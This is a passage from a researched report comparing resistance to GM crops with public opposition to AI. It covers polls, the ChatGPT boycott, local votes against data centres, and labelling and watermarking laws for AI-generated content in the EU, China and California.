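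PhilRice, the state institute that developed the rice, asked the Supreme Court to reverse the decision. In December 2025 the court was still reviewing the decision and government projects to distribute the rice had stopped, according to Manila Bulletin's *Philippines' genetically engineered crops development in limbo* (2025). In June 2026 a local news site mentioned Supreme Court rulings on the two crops, but it gave no dates and may have meant the appeals court's rulings.

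GM corn covered 741,000 hectares of the same country by February 2025, up from about 11,000 two decades earlier. It is mostly used as animal feed, and private farmers profit from it. The courts stopped the two crops that people would have eaten directly.

In April 2026 Philippine regulators approved another GM rice, with extra iron and zinc. It still needs to be registered as a variety and tested in the field, according to ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026). Its developers intend it to supply 30 to 50 percent of the iron and zinc that young children and pregnant women need. MASIPAG wants the approval suspended. It argues that malnutrition comes from poverty and falling wages and that the rice would draw small farmers into debt, according to Davao Today's *MASIPAG flags biosafety concerns over approval of iron-zinc enriched rice* (2026).

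Filipino shoppers have had no say in the rejection of Golden Rice, because it never reached them in quantity. ISAAA's *Building Public Trust and Improving Market Access Could Strengthen Golden Rice Acceptance* (2026) reports a survey of 333 Filipino adults, in which those who trusted the information they had and expected to find the rice in shops were the most willing to eat it. Nobody can yet check those answers against purchases.

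### Where the resistance weakened

Most British supermarkets had promised that the chickens behind their own-brand meat and eggs would eat no GM feed. In April 2013, Tesco, Sainsbury's, Marks & Spencer and the Co-operative dropped the requirement, following Asda and Morrisons. They blamed a shortage of non-GM soya. Brazil, which had supplied it in 1999, had since moved mostly to GM seed, so the cheap substitute that had made the original promises easy to keep was disappearing. Meat from chickens given GM feed needed no label, but own-brand food with GM ingredients did, and the same shops continued to keep those ingredients out.

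GM wheat came back by a route designed to avoid the export risk that had stopped Monsanto's. The Argentine company Bioceres developed a wheat with a sunflower gene that helps it withstand drought. Argentina approved it in 2020 on condition that Brazil, its biggest wheat customer, agreed to buy it. Brazil accepted the flour in 2021, and Argentina allowed commercial planting in 2022. Some export risk remained, but Bioceres had Brazil's approval before it sold the seed. Brazil later allowed its own farmers to grow the wheat, and the US Department of Agriculture cleared it in August 2024, though American wheat groups expected sales to be years away. The planted area is still tiny. All GM crops other than soybeans, maize, cotton and canola, wheat included, covered 1.7 million hectares in 2025.

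The largest change concerns gene editing, which alters a plant's own DNA at a chosen point without necessarily leaving a gene from another species in it. In 2018 the EU's highest court ruled that the GMO laws covered such plants. The EU adopted a new regulation on 17 June 2026, but the old rules remain in force until it applies, which the European Commission says will be from 17 July 2028.

The law divides edited plants into two groups. Plants with a limited number of changes that conventional breeding could also have produced will count as ordinary plants. Their seed bags must carry a label, but food made from them need not. Plants with more extensive changes stay under the GMO rules, with full labelling, and member states can still forbid farmers to grow them. Organic farmers may use neither. Osborne Clarke's *Food law* (2026) notes that plants edited to tolerate herbicides or make an insecticide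 cannot qualify for the first group. Those are the two main GM traits, so the looser rules exclude the kinds of crops that caused the original dispute.

England had moved first, with a 2023 act and 2025 regulations that let companies sell food from "precision bred" plants without a label. On 4 June 2026 the High Court found the regulations unlawful. Officials had wrongly told the minister that the act gave him no power to require labels, and the judge held that this mistake had narrowed his choices. *Gene-editing regulations face High Court remedy hearing* (Case, 2026) reported that a separate hearing in November would decide whether to strike the regulations down. Meanwhile the farm ministry kept processing applications and, according to the campaign site GMWatch's *Court papers reveal Defra's secret bid*, decided within weeks of the ruling to keep its policy of not requiring labels.

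Campaigners want a label so that supermarkets can avoid edited wheat as they avoided GM soya. Without one, a shop would have to ask its suppliers, and often no test could check the answer, because the edit may be identical to a natural mutation. Governments changed the law for reasons that included climate, imports and competitiveness, and hardly any edited food is yet on European shelves, so neither change shows that shoppers now accept it.

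### Where it held

In July 2013 Monsanto said it would withdraw nearly all its pending applications to grow new GM crops in the EU, because it saw no prospect of selling the seed there. It kept seeking permission to import GM harvests, which European feed makers wanted. Its successors have not brought a new GM crop to EU fields, where farmers still grow one GM maize. In October 2026 GMWatch, which opposes the technology, conceded in *Review 606* that the industry had won on gene editing, but noted that the industry had been unable to roll back the restrictions on existing GM crops.

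GM salmon failed in North America, where the law allowed it. AquaBounty gave Atlantic salmon a growth-hormone gene from another salmon, with a switch that keeps the gene on all year, so the fish reach market size in about half the usual time. American regulators approved the salmon in 2015, some twenty years after the company first approached them. By then Kroger, Safeway, Target and other large chains had said they would not sell it. The first American sales came in 2021, mostly through distributors, and in December 2024 the company announced that it would stop farming fish and cull its remaining stock.

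AquaBounty ran out of money while building a large fish farm in Ohio whose estimated cost had risen steeply. Campaigners count the salmon's failure as a victory, and the chains' refusal to sell it must have hurt the company, but growing salmon on land is expensive whether or not the fish are genetically modified. Atlantic Sapphire, which raises ordinary salmon in tanks in Florida, has also lost heavily. AquaBounty never produced enough fish to show whether shoppers would have bought them.

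### Which cause did the most damage

Choices' *Public Concerns, Farm-Level Performance, and the GM Crop Debate* attributes the uneven spread of GM crops to regulatory design, public concern and political resistance. The table adds commercial causes and gives the best measure of each.

| What kept the crop out | Clearest case | Best measure | What the measure cannot settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers refusing it | Zeneca's tomato paste, after 1998 | About a third of bidders in the French auctions | Whether people do the same in shops |
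| Companies fearing refusal | Beet sugar before Vermont's label | A price fall of about 13 percent | How much was due to limits on Mexican sugar |
| National bans | Maize in Africa | $69 billion of lost output in 2019 | Why each government imposed its ban |
| Risk to exports | Monsanto's spring wheat | A forecast loss of 30 to 50 percent of exports | Whether buyers would have carried out their threat |
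| Weak or costly product | Flavr Savr tomato, GM salmon | Production cost against price | Whether a better version would have sold |

The evidence is weakest for shoppers directly refusing to buy genetically modified food. Only the beet sugar estimate puts a market price on companies' fear of that refusal, and it covers one ingredient over one year.

Bans account for by far the largest measured loss, partly because economists can compare countries with and without them but have no data on seeds that companies never developed. The case for blaming public hostility is also strongest for bans, but the hostility led to them through ministers and courts and, in Africa and Mexico, through fear of losing customers in Europe.

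## Opposition to AI and what its buyers have done, 2017 to 2026

In March 2017, 61 percent of EU respondents to a Eurobarometer survey had a positive view of robots and artificial intelligence, though few had knowingly used either. On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed questions in fluent prose and is free to try. Since then, Americans have taken up AI quickly and become more uneasy about it.

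### How opinion moved

Pew Research Center has asked Americans six times whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The percentages in the table come from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, and the dates come from its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026).

| Survey | More concerned | Both equally | More excited | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
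|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 41% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 43% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 59% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 56% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 52% |
| June 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 47% |

Nearly all the rise came between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. Pew ran the December survey less than three weeks after ChatGPT's release, when most people had probably not tried it. The 2021 question was longer and described AI as computer programs that learn to do human tasks. Answers hardly changed when Pew shortened it, so the wording does not explain the later rise.

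Overall concern has been level since 2023, partly because it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. The 2026 sample was 3,488 people, with a margin of error of 1.8 points. The margins for single age groups are wider, but not wide enough to explain changes of that size.

Younger adults use chatbots the most, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for their worry about AI. Concern about jobs explains it better. In June 2026, 73 percent of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61 percent two years earlier.

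Someone can be more concerned than excited about AI and still use it every day, and Pew's question doesn't measure support for restricting it. Other polls from 2026 come closer to measuring this. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February Pew survey of 5,119 adults, in which 63 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 percent too slowly. Forty percent expected it to harm society over the next 20 years, and 16 percent expected it to do good. People were less pessimistic about their own lives, with 31 percent expecting harm and 23 percent a benefit.

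In an Economist/YouGov poll from May, 68 percent of Republicans and 77 percent of Democrats said AI was moving too fast, according to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here*. In The Atlantic's *The AI Backlash Could Get Very Ugly* (2026), the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily attributes the unease about AI to the last 20 years of technology, which he says have left many Americans "not convinced they're going to be the winners".

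A Swiss study gives better evidence that ChatGPT's arrival changed opinion, because it used the same questionnaire before and after. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 1,514 people in early 2022 and 1,488 in the summer of 2023, with quotas for age, gender and language region. Respondents rated how acceptable it was to use AI in seven kinds of decision. The share answering "not acceptable at all" rose from 23 to 30 percent, and the share who wanted humans alone to decide rose from 18 to 26 percent. Acceptance fell significantly in four of the seven cases.

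The two survey waves had different respondents, so the study cannot show whether any individual changed their mind. Swiss news coverage of AI also grew sharply over the same 17 months, so people may have reacted to using ChatGPT, to reading about it, or to something else that happened then.

Opinions of AI also depend on what it is used for, which a single national percentage doesn't show. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025), a review of 251 studies, found that people are more accepting when AI assists a person, as in medical diagnosis, than when it replaces someone's judgment or threatens civil liberties.

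*Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that people in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed were less concerned about AI than Americans were. Axios cites Stanford data in which the share of people worldwide who expected AI to do more good than harm rose from 55 percent in 2024 to 59 percent in 2025.

### Who uses AI, and who pays for it

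In February 2026, 49 percent of American adults told Pew that they used chatbots, up from 33 percent in 2024, when the question was slightly different. A quarter used them daily. OpenAI's research, which *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites, counted about 700 million weekly ChatGPT users by July 2025. Most of them chose to use it, and more than 70 percent of the messages on its consumer plans had nothing to do with work.

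Others encounter AI in products they use for different reasons. Sixty percent of American adults say they read the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, and another 10 percent are not sure whether they do. Among people with jobs, 38 percent use chatbots for tasks at work, including both those who chose to and those whose employers expect it. Newsweek's staff used an AI assistant to produce *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026), so people who dislike AI may read about the backlash in an article made with it.

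Few American consumers pay for AI themselves. Mark Egan, Dominic Russel, Claire Shi and Vincent Yao studied American card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* that 2.9 percent of consumers in their data paid at least one of the four companies in April 2026. Lisa (2026) reports in *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* that the data cover 174 million consumers and that the largest providers keep fewer than half of their subscribers for a year. Personal card records would not include people whose employers pay for their subscriptions.

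OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless had a combined annualised revenue of $100 billion by July, according to Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026). Little of that can come from American households. The United States has about 270 million adults, and 2.9 percent of them is just under 8 million. If each paid $20 a month, a common price for a basic plan, they would spend about $1.9 billion a year. Even if the average payment were five times as high, it would add up to less than a tenth of the total. The rest must come mainly from businesses and from customers abroad.

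The polls therefore measure the feelings of people who supply little of the industry's revenue, and most Americans who are angry with an AI company have no subscription to cancel.

### The boycott of ChatGPT

The largest consumer boycott so far, QuitGPT, began in January 2026. Its organisers objected to OpenAI's politics, including a $25 million donation by the company's president, Greg Brockman, to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports President Trump.

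The boycott grew suddenly at the end of February. Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, had refused to loosen its safeguards for military use and lost its Pentagon contract, while OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon. On Saturday 28 February, American uninstalls of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent from the previous day, according to the app-data firm Sensor Tower. Over the four days to 3 March, daily uninstalls were about three times the previous month's average. Claude passed ChatGPT in American downloads for the first time, but the long-term effect on Anthropic's business was unclear, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026).

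Uninstalling an app doesn't cancel a subscription, and a person can still use the chatbot in a web browser. The percentages also don't show how many people left. QuitGPT's totals measure different things. Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* reported a claim that 1.5 million people had taken some action, which could mean only sharing a message. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* reported a claim of 2.5 million signatures. By June the campaign had counted 700,000 pledges to cancel, according to Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026).

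Even the largest number claimed is less than 0.4 percent of the 700 million people who used ChatGPT each week in mid-2025. If all 700,000 people who pledged had been paying $20 a month and none came back, OpenAI would have lost $168 million a year. That is a large loss for a campaign to cause, but a small fraction of OpenAI's revenue.

Claude's gain among users was also smaller than the download charts suggested. In three waves of a survey by the research group Epoch AI, Claude's estimated share was 3.0, 4.4 and then 4.3 percent. The analytics firm Similarweb warned that factors other than the Pentagon dispute may have helped raise Claude's downloads.

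However large the boycott was, most of the customers who left ChatGPT seem to have gone to another AI company. Campaigners on social media urged people to switch to Claude, which was easy because the two do much the same things. People who switched as part of the boycott objected to OpenAI's conduct but remained AI customers. In June, as OpenAI prepared to sell shares to the public, the campaign was still urging people to delete ChatGPT, according to *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (Caswell, 2026).

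In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of its employees protested. The Pentagon continued the programme, which had begun in 2017, with other contractors, including Palantir.

### Withdrawn advertisements and school bans

Companies have also retreated after complaints about particular uses of AI. In 2024 Google stopped showing an Olympics advertisement in which a father asks its chatbot to write his daughter's fan letter. The same year Microsoft postponed Recall, a feature that regularly saves screenshots, and later released it switched off by default. Apple suspended AI summaries of news alerts in January 2025 after the BBC complained that one had attributed a false story to it. That December, McDonald's in the Netherlands took down a Christmas advertisement made with AI.

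Each company gave up one advertisement or feature and kept using AI elsewhere. The complaints embarrassed the companies, but nobody measured whether the complaints reduced sales, and viewers who disliked a commercial were not being offered an AI product they could refuse to buy. Some other companies now advertise that people made their work, which is closer to the non-GMO mark.

Schools went further, because a school can refuse AI on behalf of people who would happily use it. In September 2026, New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest American school districts, announced bans on students' use of generative AI, which produces text and images. New York's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles's is a moratorium for all students, as Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (2026). These bans cover every company's product, so a rival cannot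 gain the lost business, as Anthropic did from OpenAI. But a district cannot stop a pupil from using a free chatbot at home, and a ban may reduce use at school more than it reduces any company's revenue.

### The fight over data centres

Opponents have had far more effect on data centres, the warehouses full of computers where AI runs. The largest ones now under development need as much electricity as a city. Neighbours object to their use of power and water, to the noise and the emissions from backup generators, and to tax breaks for the owners. In a September 2025 poll reported by Fortune (2025), only 44 percent of Americans said they would welcome a data centre nearby.

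The publication Heatmap counted two American data center projects that developers or officials cancelled after local opposition in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). Counts for 2026 come from two other trackers. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security consultancy 10a Labs, counts projects that opposition has blocked or delayed. Its totals for the first two quarters appear in its *Q1 2026* and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The firm Relae counts only cancellations, and its third-quarter figures appear in McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026).

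| Period | Counted by | What it counts | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Heatmap | Cancelled | 25 | Not given |
| January–March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 75 | $130 billion |
| April–June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | 45 | $68 billion |
| July–September 2026 | Relae | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |

Relae's count of cancellations more than doubled in a year, from seven in the third quarter of 2025 to 16. Local governments formally rejected seven of the 16 projects and stopped four more with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

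The dollar figures add up what developers had planned to spend, including on delayed projects that may still go ahead. In February 2026 the research firm Sightline had only nine cancelled projects in its database and found that most of the troubled projects faced delays, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). More than a quarter of the 110 data centres due to open in 2025 were late, though projects can be late for many reasons besides protest.

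When a project is blocked, developers can also spend the money elsewhere. CoStar, a property-data company, reports that some are turning to existing industrial sites and to communities that want data centres, while others are abandoning projects. Nobody has published a count of the blocked projects that were later built elsewhere, so the cost to the industry is uncertain.

### From town councils to state capitals

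*Grassroots groups blocked 75 data center projects worth $130 billion* (Stan, 2026) reports that the number of local groups opposing data centres more than doubled in early 2026, to 833 in 49 states. Many campaigned for moratoria, which are temporary halts while officials write rules. The moratorium in Edmond, Oklahoma, for example, stops the city from accepting applications to rezone land for a data centre or to build one.

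Some opponents of data centres took the question to local voters. In April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, where a large data centre was already under way, voted about two to one to limit future ones (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*). In June, Monterey Park, near Los Angeles, voted 10,321 to 1,362 to ban data centres from the city (Fox Business, *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*). Only another vote can lift that ban.

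States found it harder to act. Legislators proposed statewide moratoria in 14 states early in the year. Maine's legislature passed one, which would have paused new data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it. On 14 July, New York became the first state with a moratorium when Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order pausing state environmental permits for up to a year for projects of 50 megawatts or more, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026). The order halted $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026).

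By September some governments were restricting data centres before anyone had proposed one, as Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes. Boise, Idaho, did so in November, when it had no applications for a very large data centre.

### The November 2026 elections

By 4 November 2026, the day after the general election, voters had decided 47 local measures on data centres that year, according to Greenwood, who cites the election reference site Ballotpedia. The side that wanted tighter control won 46 of them. The industry's only victory in November was in Harwood, North Dakota (Miller, 2026, *Voters overwhelmingly reject data centers in local referenda*).

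Some of these votes are binding and others are advisory. Nearly 80 percent of voters in Joliet, Illinois, opposed data centres for AI, but the city council does not have to follow the vote. Janesville, Wisconsin, passed a binding measure (Schulz, 2026, *Janesville Passes Referendum Limiting Data Centers, Part of National Wave*). According to Ballotpedia, the city now needs voters' approval to allow any project costing more than $450 million on the undeveloped parts of an old car-factory site, where a developer had proposed an $8 billion data centre.

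A record of 46 to 1 overstates national hostility, because measures reach the ballot mostly where opponents have organised. It is better evidence that developers lose when communities with active opposition campaigns vote.

Most winners of the 2026 races for Congress and governor supported regulating or restricting data centres without supporting a ban or moratorium. Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) found that 78 percent of 393 winning candidates for Congress supported regulation or restrictions, while 16 percent supported a ban or moratorium. Of 34 winning governors, 32 supported regulation or restrictions and 12 supported a ban or moratorium.

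Sources disagree about how much the issue affected votes. Miller quotes a poll in which more than half of midterm voters called AI and data centres a major or crucial factor in their choice. But ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press report, notes that data centres were not among the top issues for most voters. Both can be true, since a voter can call several issues major and still rank electricity bills or prices well above AI. Democrats often combined the issues by blaming data centres for expensive power.

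This also makes it hard to count the votes as a rejection of AI. Clayton Tucker, whom Texans elected as agriculture commissioner, told the Associated Press that ranchers everywhere were worried about their water. A rancher could vote for him because of that worry and still use ChatGPT every day.

In Texas, the incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, had called on her predecessor to impose a moratorium until legislators could pass restrictions, and the incoming senator, James Talarico, wanted to end a sales-tax exemption for data centres, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). By early December neither had happened. Cities acted fastest. Within ten days of the election, Boise adopted its moratorium and Edmond extended its own to June 2027.

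### Why a permit gives opponents more power than a purchase

Edmond's council, which voted 5 to 0, can keep every new data centre out of the city with just those five votes, whereas the 700,000 people who pledged to give up ChatGPT could not noticeably reduce OpenAI's income.

When one customer refuses a product, the company loses one sale and everyone else keeps buying. A boycott works only if many people join, and each of them gives up something useful. Many people who worry about AI don't pay for it, so they have no payments to withhold.

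A data-centre developer, by contrast, needs permission before it can build. Depending on the place, it may need the council to rezone the land, the state to issue environmental permits, and a utility to supply the power. Opponents can stop the project by blocking any one of the approvals it needs. The people who decide are few, live nearby and often face re-election. In Festus, Missouri, voters removed council members who had approved a $6 billion data centre. Opponents can also keep using AI, because it can run in a data centre in another county.

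A town that keeps a building out cannot stop the company from building in the next county. Suppose a developer would accept any of ten counties, and each independently has a 70 percent chance of refusing. The chance that all ten refuse is 0.7 to the tenth power, or less than 3 percent, so the developer will almost certainly build. If each county's chance of refusing rises to 95 percent, the chance that all ten refuse rises to 60 percent. On these invented figures, local opposition may delay construction and make it more expensive, but it is likely to stop it only if nearly every county is opposed.

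Statewide moratoria matter for the same reason. New York's order replaced many separate local decisions with one, and a developer it blocks has to build in another state. Under a national moratorium, the developer would have to build in another country. Some members of Congress have proposed one for certain AI data centres, but the Associated Press expects that President Trump, a strong supporter of the industry, may stall any federal crackdown.

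Before the elections, investors had already noticed the difference between public opinion of AI and permits for data centres. In May, Morgan Stanley's analysts described public resistance as a "binding constraint" on the industry, especially on data centres, according to Axios. They worried about computing power, which AI companies need to serve existing customers.

### How the industry has responded

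AI companies and their executives have spent heavily on politics. Besides his gift to MAGA Inc., Brockman gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a political committee that wants lighter regulation of AI. Anthropic also funded candidates, with mixed results, according to a critic's account of election night, *We Won A Battle In The Data Center War* (Lansing, 2026). Scott Wiener, one of the candidates Anthropic favoured, won a San Francisco seat in Congress.

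Companies have advertised too. Meta, which owns Facebook, ran television commercials in late 2025 about the jobs its data centre had brought to Altoona, Iowa. But political campaigns spent more than $380 million in 2026 on television advertisements that mentioned data centres. Democrats outspent Republicans on these advertisements by more than three to one, and many of the Democrats promised to restrict data centres.

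Executives whom Axios interviewed at several leading AI companies were surprised to hear how negative the polls were. The industry's tone changed after the elections. On 5 November OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds, and asked federal, state and local lawmakers to write "clear rules". Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, a trade association, said that developers had to keep building trust, but warned that places with moratoria could lose tax revenue and payments from technology companies.

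Some of the newly elected officials may settle for rules the industry could accept. David Crowley, the incoming governor of Wisconsin, opposed a moratorium until his Republican opponent pressed him to take a harder line, and then supported one. After winning, he told the Associated Press that he was considering requiring developers to disclose how much water and energy they use, show that a community supports a project, and protect other customers from the cost of its power.

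## AI labels and human-made certification

People can refuse AI-made work only if they can recognise it. By December 2026 the European Union, China and California all had laws on labelling AI output, and some writers, brands and websites were advertising their work as human-made. The laws use two kinds of label, a visible notice and a hidden mark in the file that only software can detect.

### The European Union

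Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which covers labelling, has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains how the article divides duties between providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them professionally.

Providers must make sure people know from the start when they are talking to a chatbot, unless it is obvious. They must also put a hidden mark in the text, images, audio and video that their systems generate. Deployers must put a visible label on deepfakes, meaning images, audio or video that resemble real people, places or events and would wrongly seem authentic. They must also label AI-generated text they publish to inform people about matters of public interest, such as politics or health.

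The EU AI Act's labelling rules have wide exemptions. Providers do not have to mark source code, or text in which the AI only corrected spelling or grammar. The Act does not apply to someone who makes a deepfake privately and not for regular income. Satire and art need only a notice that does not spoil the work.

AI-generated text on matters of public interest needs no label if a qualified person has reviewed its substance, or if an editor controls it and someone takes legal responsibility for publishing it. A newspaper can therefore publish a chatbot-drafted article without a label as long as an editor checks it. Publishers can avoid the AI label by employing an editor, much as European food makers avoided the GM label by changing their recipes. This exemption suits a law meant to prevent deception, but it doesn't help readers who object to machine writing even when it is accurate.

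Advertisers can also avoid labelling some AI images. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's guidelines treat an AI image that could mislead people about a product's appearance as a deepfake. An image of a real product against an AI-generated background does not count as one, provided the advertisement doesn't mislead people about the product.

In the summer of 2026 the EU delayed other parts of the Act but left nearly all the labelling duties in place. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that an amending regulation moved the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027. The regulation made one concession on labelling, which gave companies with systems already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start adding hidden marks. Breaches can cost a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide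 turnover, whichever is higher.

A voluntary code sets out how to comply. By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed it, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (European Commission, 2026). Meta has had a policy of labelling AI content on its platforms since February 2024, according to *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Reinisch, 2026). No food company of comparable size volunteered to label GM ingredients in Europe. But Meta mostly labels what its users post, so it has little to lose from the labels.

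### China and California

China's rules took effect on 1 September 2025 and are broader than Europe's. According to AGORA's English translation, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), they cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. AI services must give each file a hidden record containing a company code and a reference number. The kinds of services listed in an earlier regulation must also add a visible label.

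Social media platforms then check what people upload. If a platform finds the hidden record, it must tell viewers that AI made the content. If there is no record but the user declares that AI made the content, the platform must say that AI may have made it. If there is no record or declaration but the platform detects traces of AI, it must label the content as suspected of being made by AI. People who post AI content must declare it, and nobody may remove the labels or supply tools for doing so.

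The main exception is that a user can ask an AI service for output with no visible label. The service must first make clear that the user is now responsible for labelling it, and must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* reports that regulators don't require platforms to run AI detectors on everything, in order to keep costs down, and rely instead on users' declarations and the platforms' own checks. Yu, the official it cites, thinks the rules have already reduced disinformation, but he is judging his own agency's work. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that authorities removed 5.61 million items and acted against 49,000 accounts. These figures don't settle whether he is right, because the campaign also targeted impersonation, vulgar content and harm to minors, and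 the total does not show how many cases involved a missing label.

California's law took effect on the same day as Europe's and covers images, video and audio but not text. Providers must add a hidden mark that identifies the company, the AI system and the time of creation, and must offer a free tool for checking whether their own system made a file. TechInformed reports a penalty of $5,000 per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) also required providers to offer users a visible label, which users could decline.

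At first the law applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users and exempted films, television and video games that users do not create. On 30 September 2026 California removed the user threshold and narrowed the media exemption, effective immediately, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

From January 2027, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) will also require social networks, search engines and similar platforms with more than two million monthly users to show people any record of origin attached to a file, and will bar them from knowingly removing it. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must embed such records in photographs and recordings by default.

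| Law | Who must act | Compulsory visible label | Hidden mark | Main exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, from August 2026 | Providers and professional users | Deepfakes; unreviewed text on public matters | Text, images, audio, video | Private use, light editing, text that a person has reviewed |
| China, from September 2025 | AI services, platforms, app stores, people who post | AI content on platforms, and output from listed services | All generated files | Users may ask for unlabelled output and label it themselves |
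| California, from August 2026 | Providers; platforms from 2027; device makers from 2028 | None | Images, audio, video | Text; some films, television and games |

Californians will see little of this labeling. The office of Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the law, said in *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) that websites "will look much the same". French bidders mostly overlooked a GM label on the back of a chocolate bar, and a hidden mark is even harder to notice. China's rules come closest to requiring a label that people see without looking for it.

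### How a hidden mark works

The European code requires providers to use two methods together for images, audio, video and formatted documents, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act — Transparency Obligations for AI-Generated Content (Article 50)* (2026). One is a signed record. The AI company's software notes which system made the file and when, and computes a short code from the file's contents. It then signs both with a digital key that only the company holds. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm the record. If somebody alters the file, the code no longer matches it.

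Most of these records follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. A C2PA record reveals tampering, but it can be removed. A screenshot of a picture, for instance, is a new file without the record.

The other method is a watermark, a faint pattern in the content itself that can survive copying. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) lists OpenAI, Apple and Nvidia among the companies working with Google on its watermarking system, SynthID.

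Watermarking text is harder, because text has no pixels to adjust. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes one method. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and several different tokens would usually fit. At each step, the software uses a secret key to split the vocabulary into two groups and makes the model more likely to choose a token from one of them. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone with the key can detect the watermark by counting how many tokens came from the favoured group.

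Suppose each group holds half the vocabulary, so that ordinary writing draws on the favoured group about half the time. The chance of ordinary writing containing at least 130 favoured tokens in a passage of 200 is less than 1 in 50,000. In a passage of 20 tokens, the chance of the same proportion, at least 13 favoured tokens, is about one in eight. The code therefore requires no watermark on text under 200 tokens, roughly a long paragraph.

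Rewriting also weakens the mark. If somebody replaces half of the 200 tokens, the expected count falls to about 115, and ordinary writing reaches that count about once in 50 times. An accusation based on that evidence would often be wrong. The code lets companies restrict their text-checking tools to verified experts, such as journalists and researchers, until the tools become more reliable, so an ordinary reader may have no official way to check a doubtful article.

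### Why grain is easier to check than an essay

A laboratory can test a sack of maize for the added DNA. That DNA is the modification itself, not a marker added to help inspectors, so every kernel that inherits the modification contains it. Refined oil and sugar contain almost none of it, which is why European food law relies on supplier records.

A watermark is weaker evidence of AI use than DNA is of genetic modification, because a watermark is in the text only if the AI company put it there and nobody has removed it. Anyone who runs a freely downloadable model on their own computer may be able to turn the watermark off. The lack of a watermark is therefore hardly evidence that a person made something, although finding one is good evidence of AI use.

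Plain text is thus more like refined oil than like grain, but it has no paper trail. Records work for soya oil because a few large companies that already keep accounts handle the beans. A writer working alone has no supplier whose records could be checked. Saved drafts prove little, since someone can copy out a chatbot's answer by hand.

Certification is more promising for photographs. A camera can digitally sign each picture as soon as it is taken, which starts a record at the source, just as a farmer does by delivering non-GM soya in a sealed container. Checkers can then follow that record instead of guessing from the finished picture whether AI made it.

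Without labels, readers can't reliably tell AI writing from human writing. In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, Porter and Machery (2024) asked 1,634 people to distinguish poems by well-known poets from ChatGPT's imitations. They were right 46.6 percent of the time, slightly worse than chance.

### Marks that people award themselves

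The voluntary marks mostly rely on trust. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, began certifying books as "Human Authored" in January 2025. An author registers a title and signs an agreement that a person wrote it, though software may be used to correct spelling and grammar. The book may then carry the Guild's mark, and readers can look it up in a public database. An author who lied would breach the agreement, but the Guild has no test that would expose the lie.

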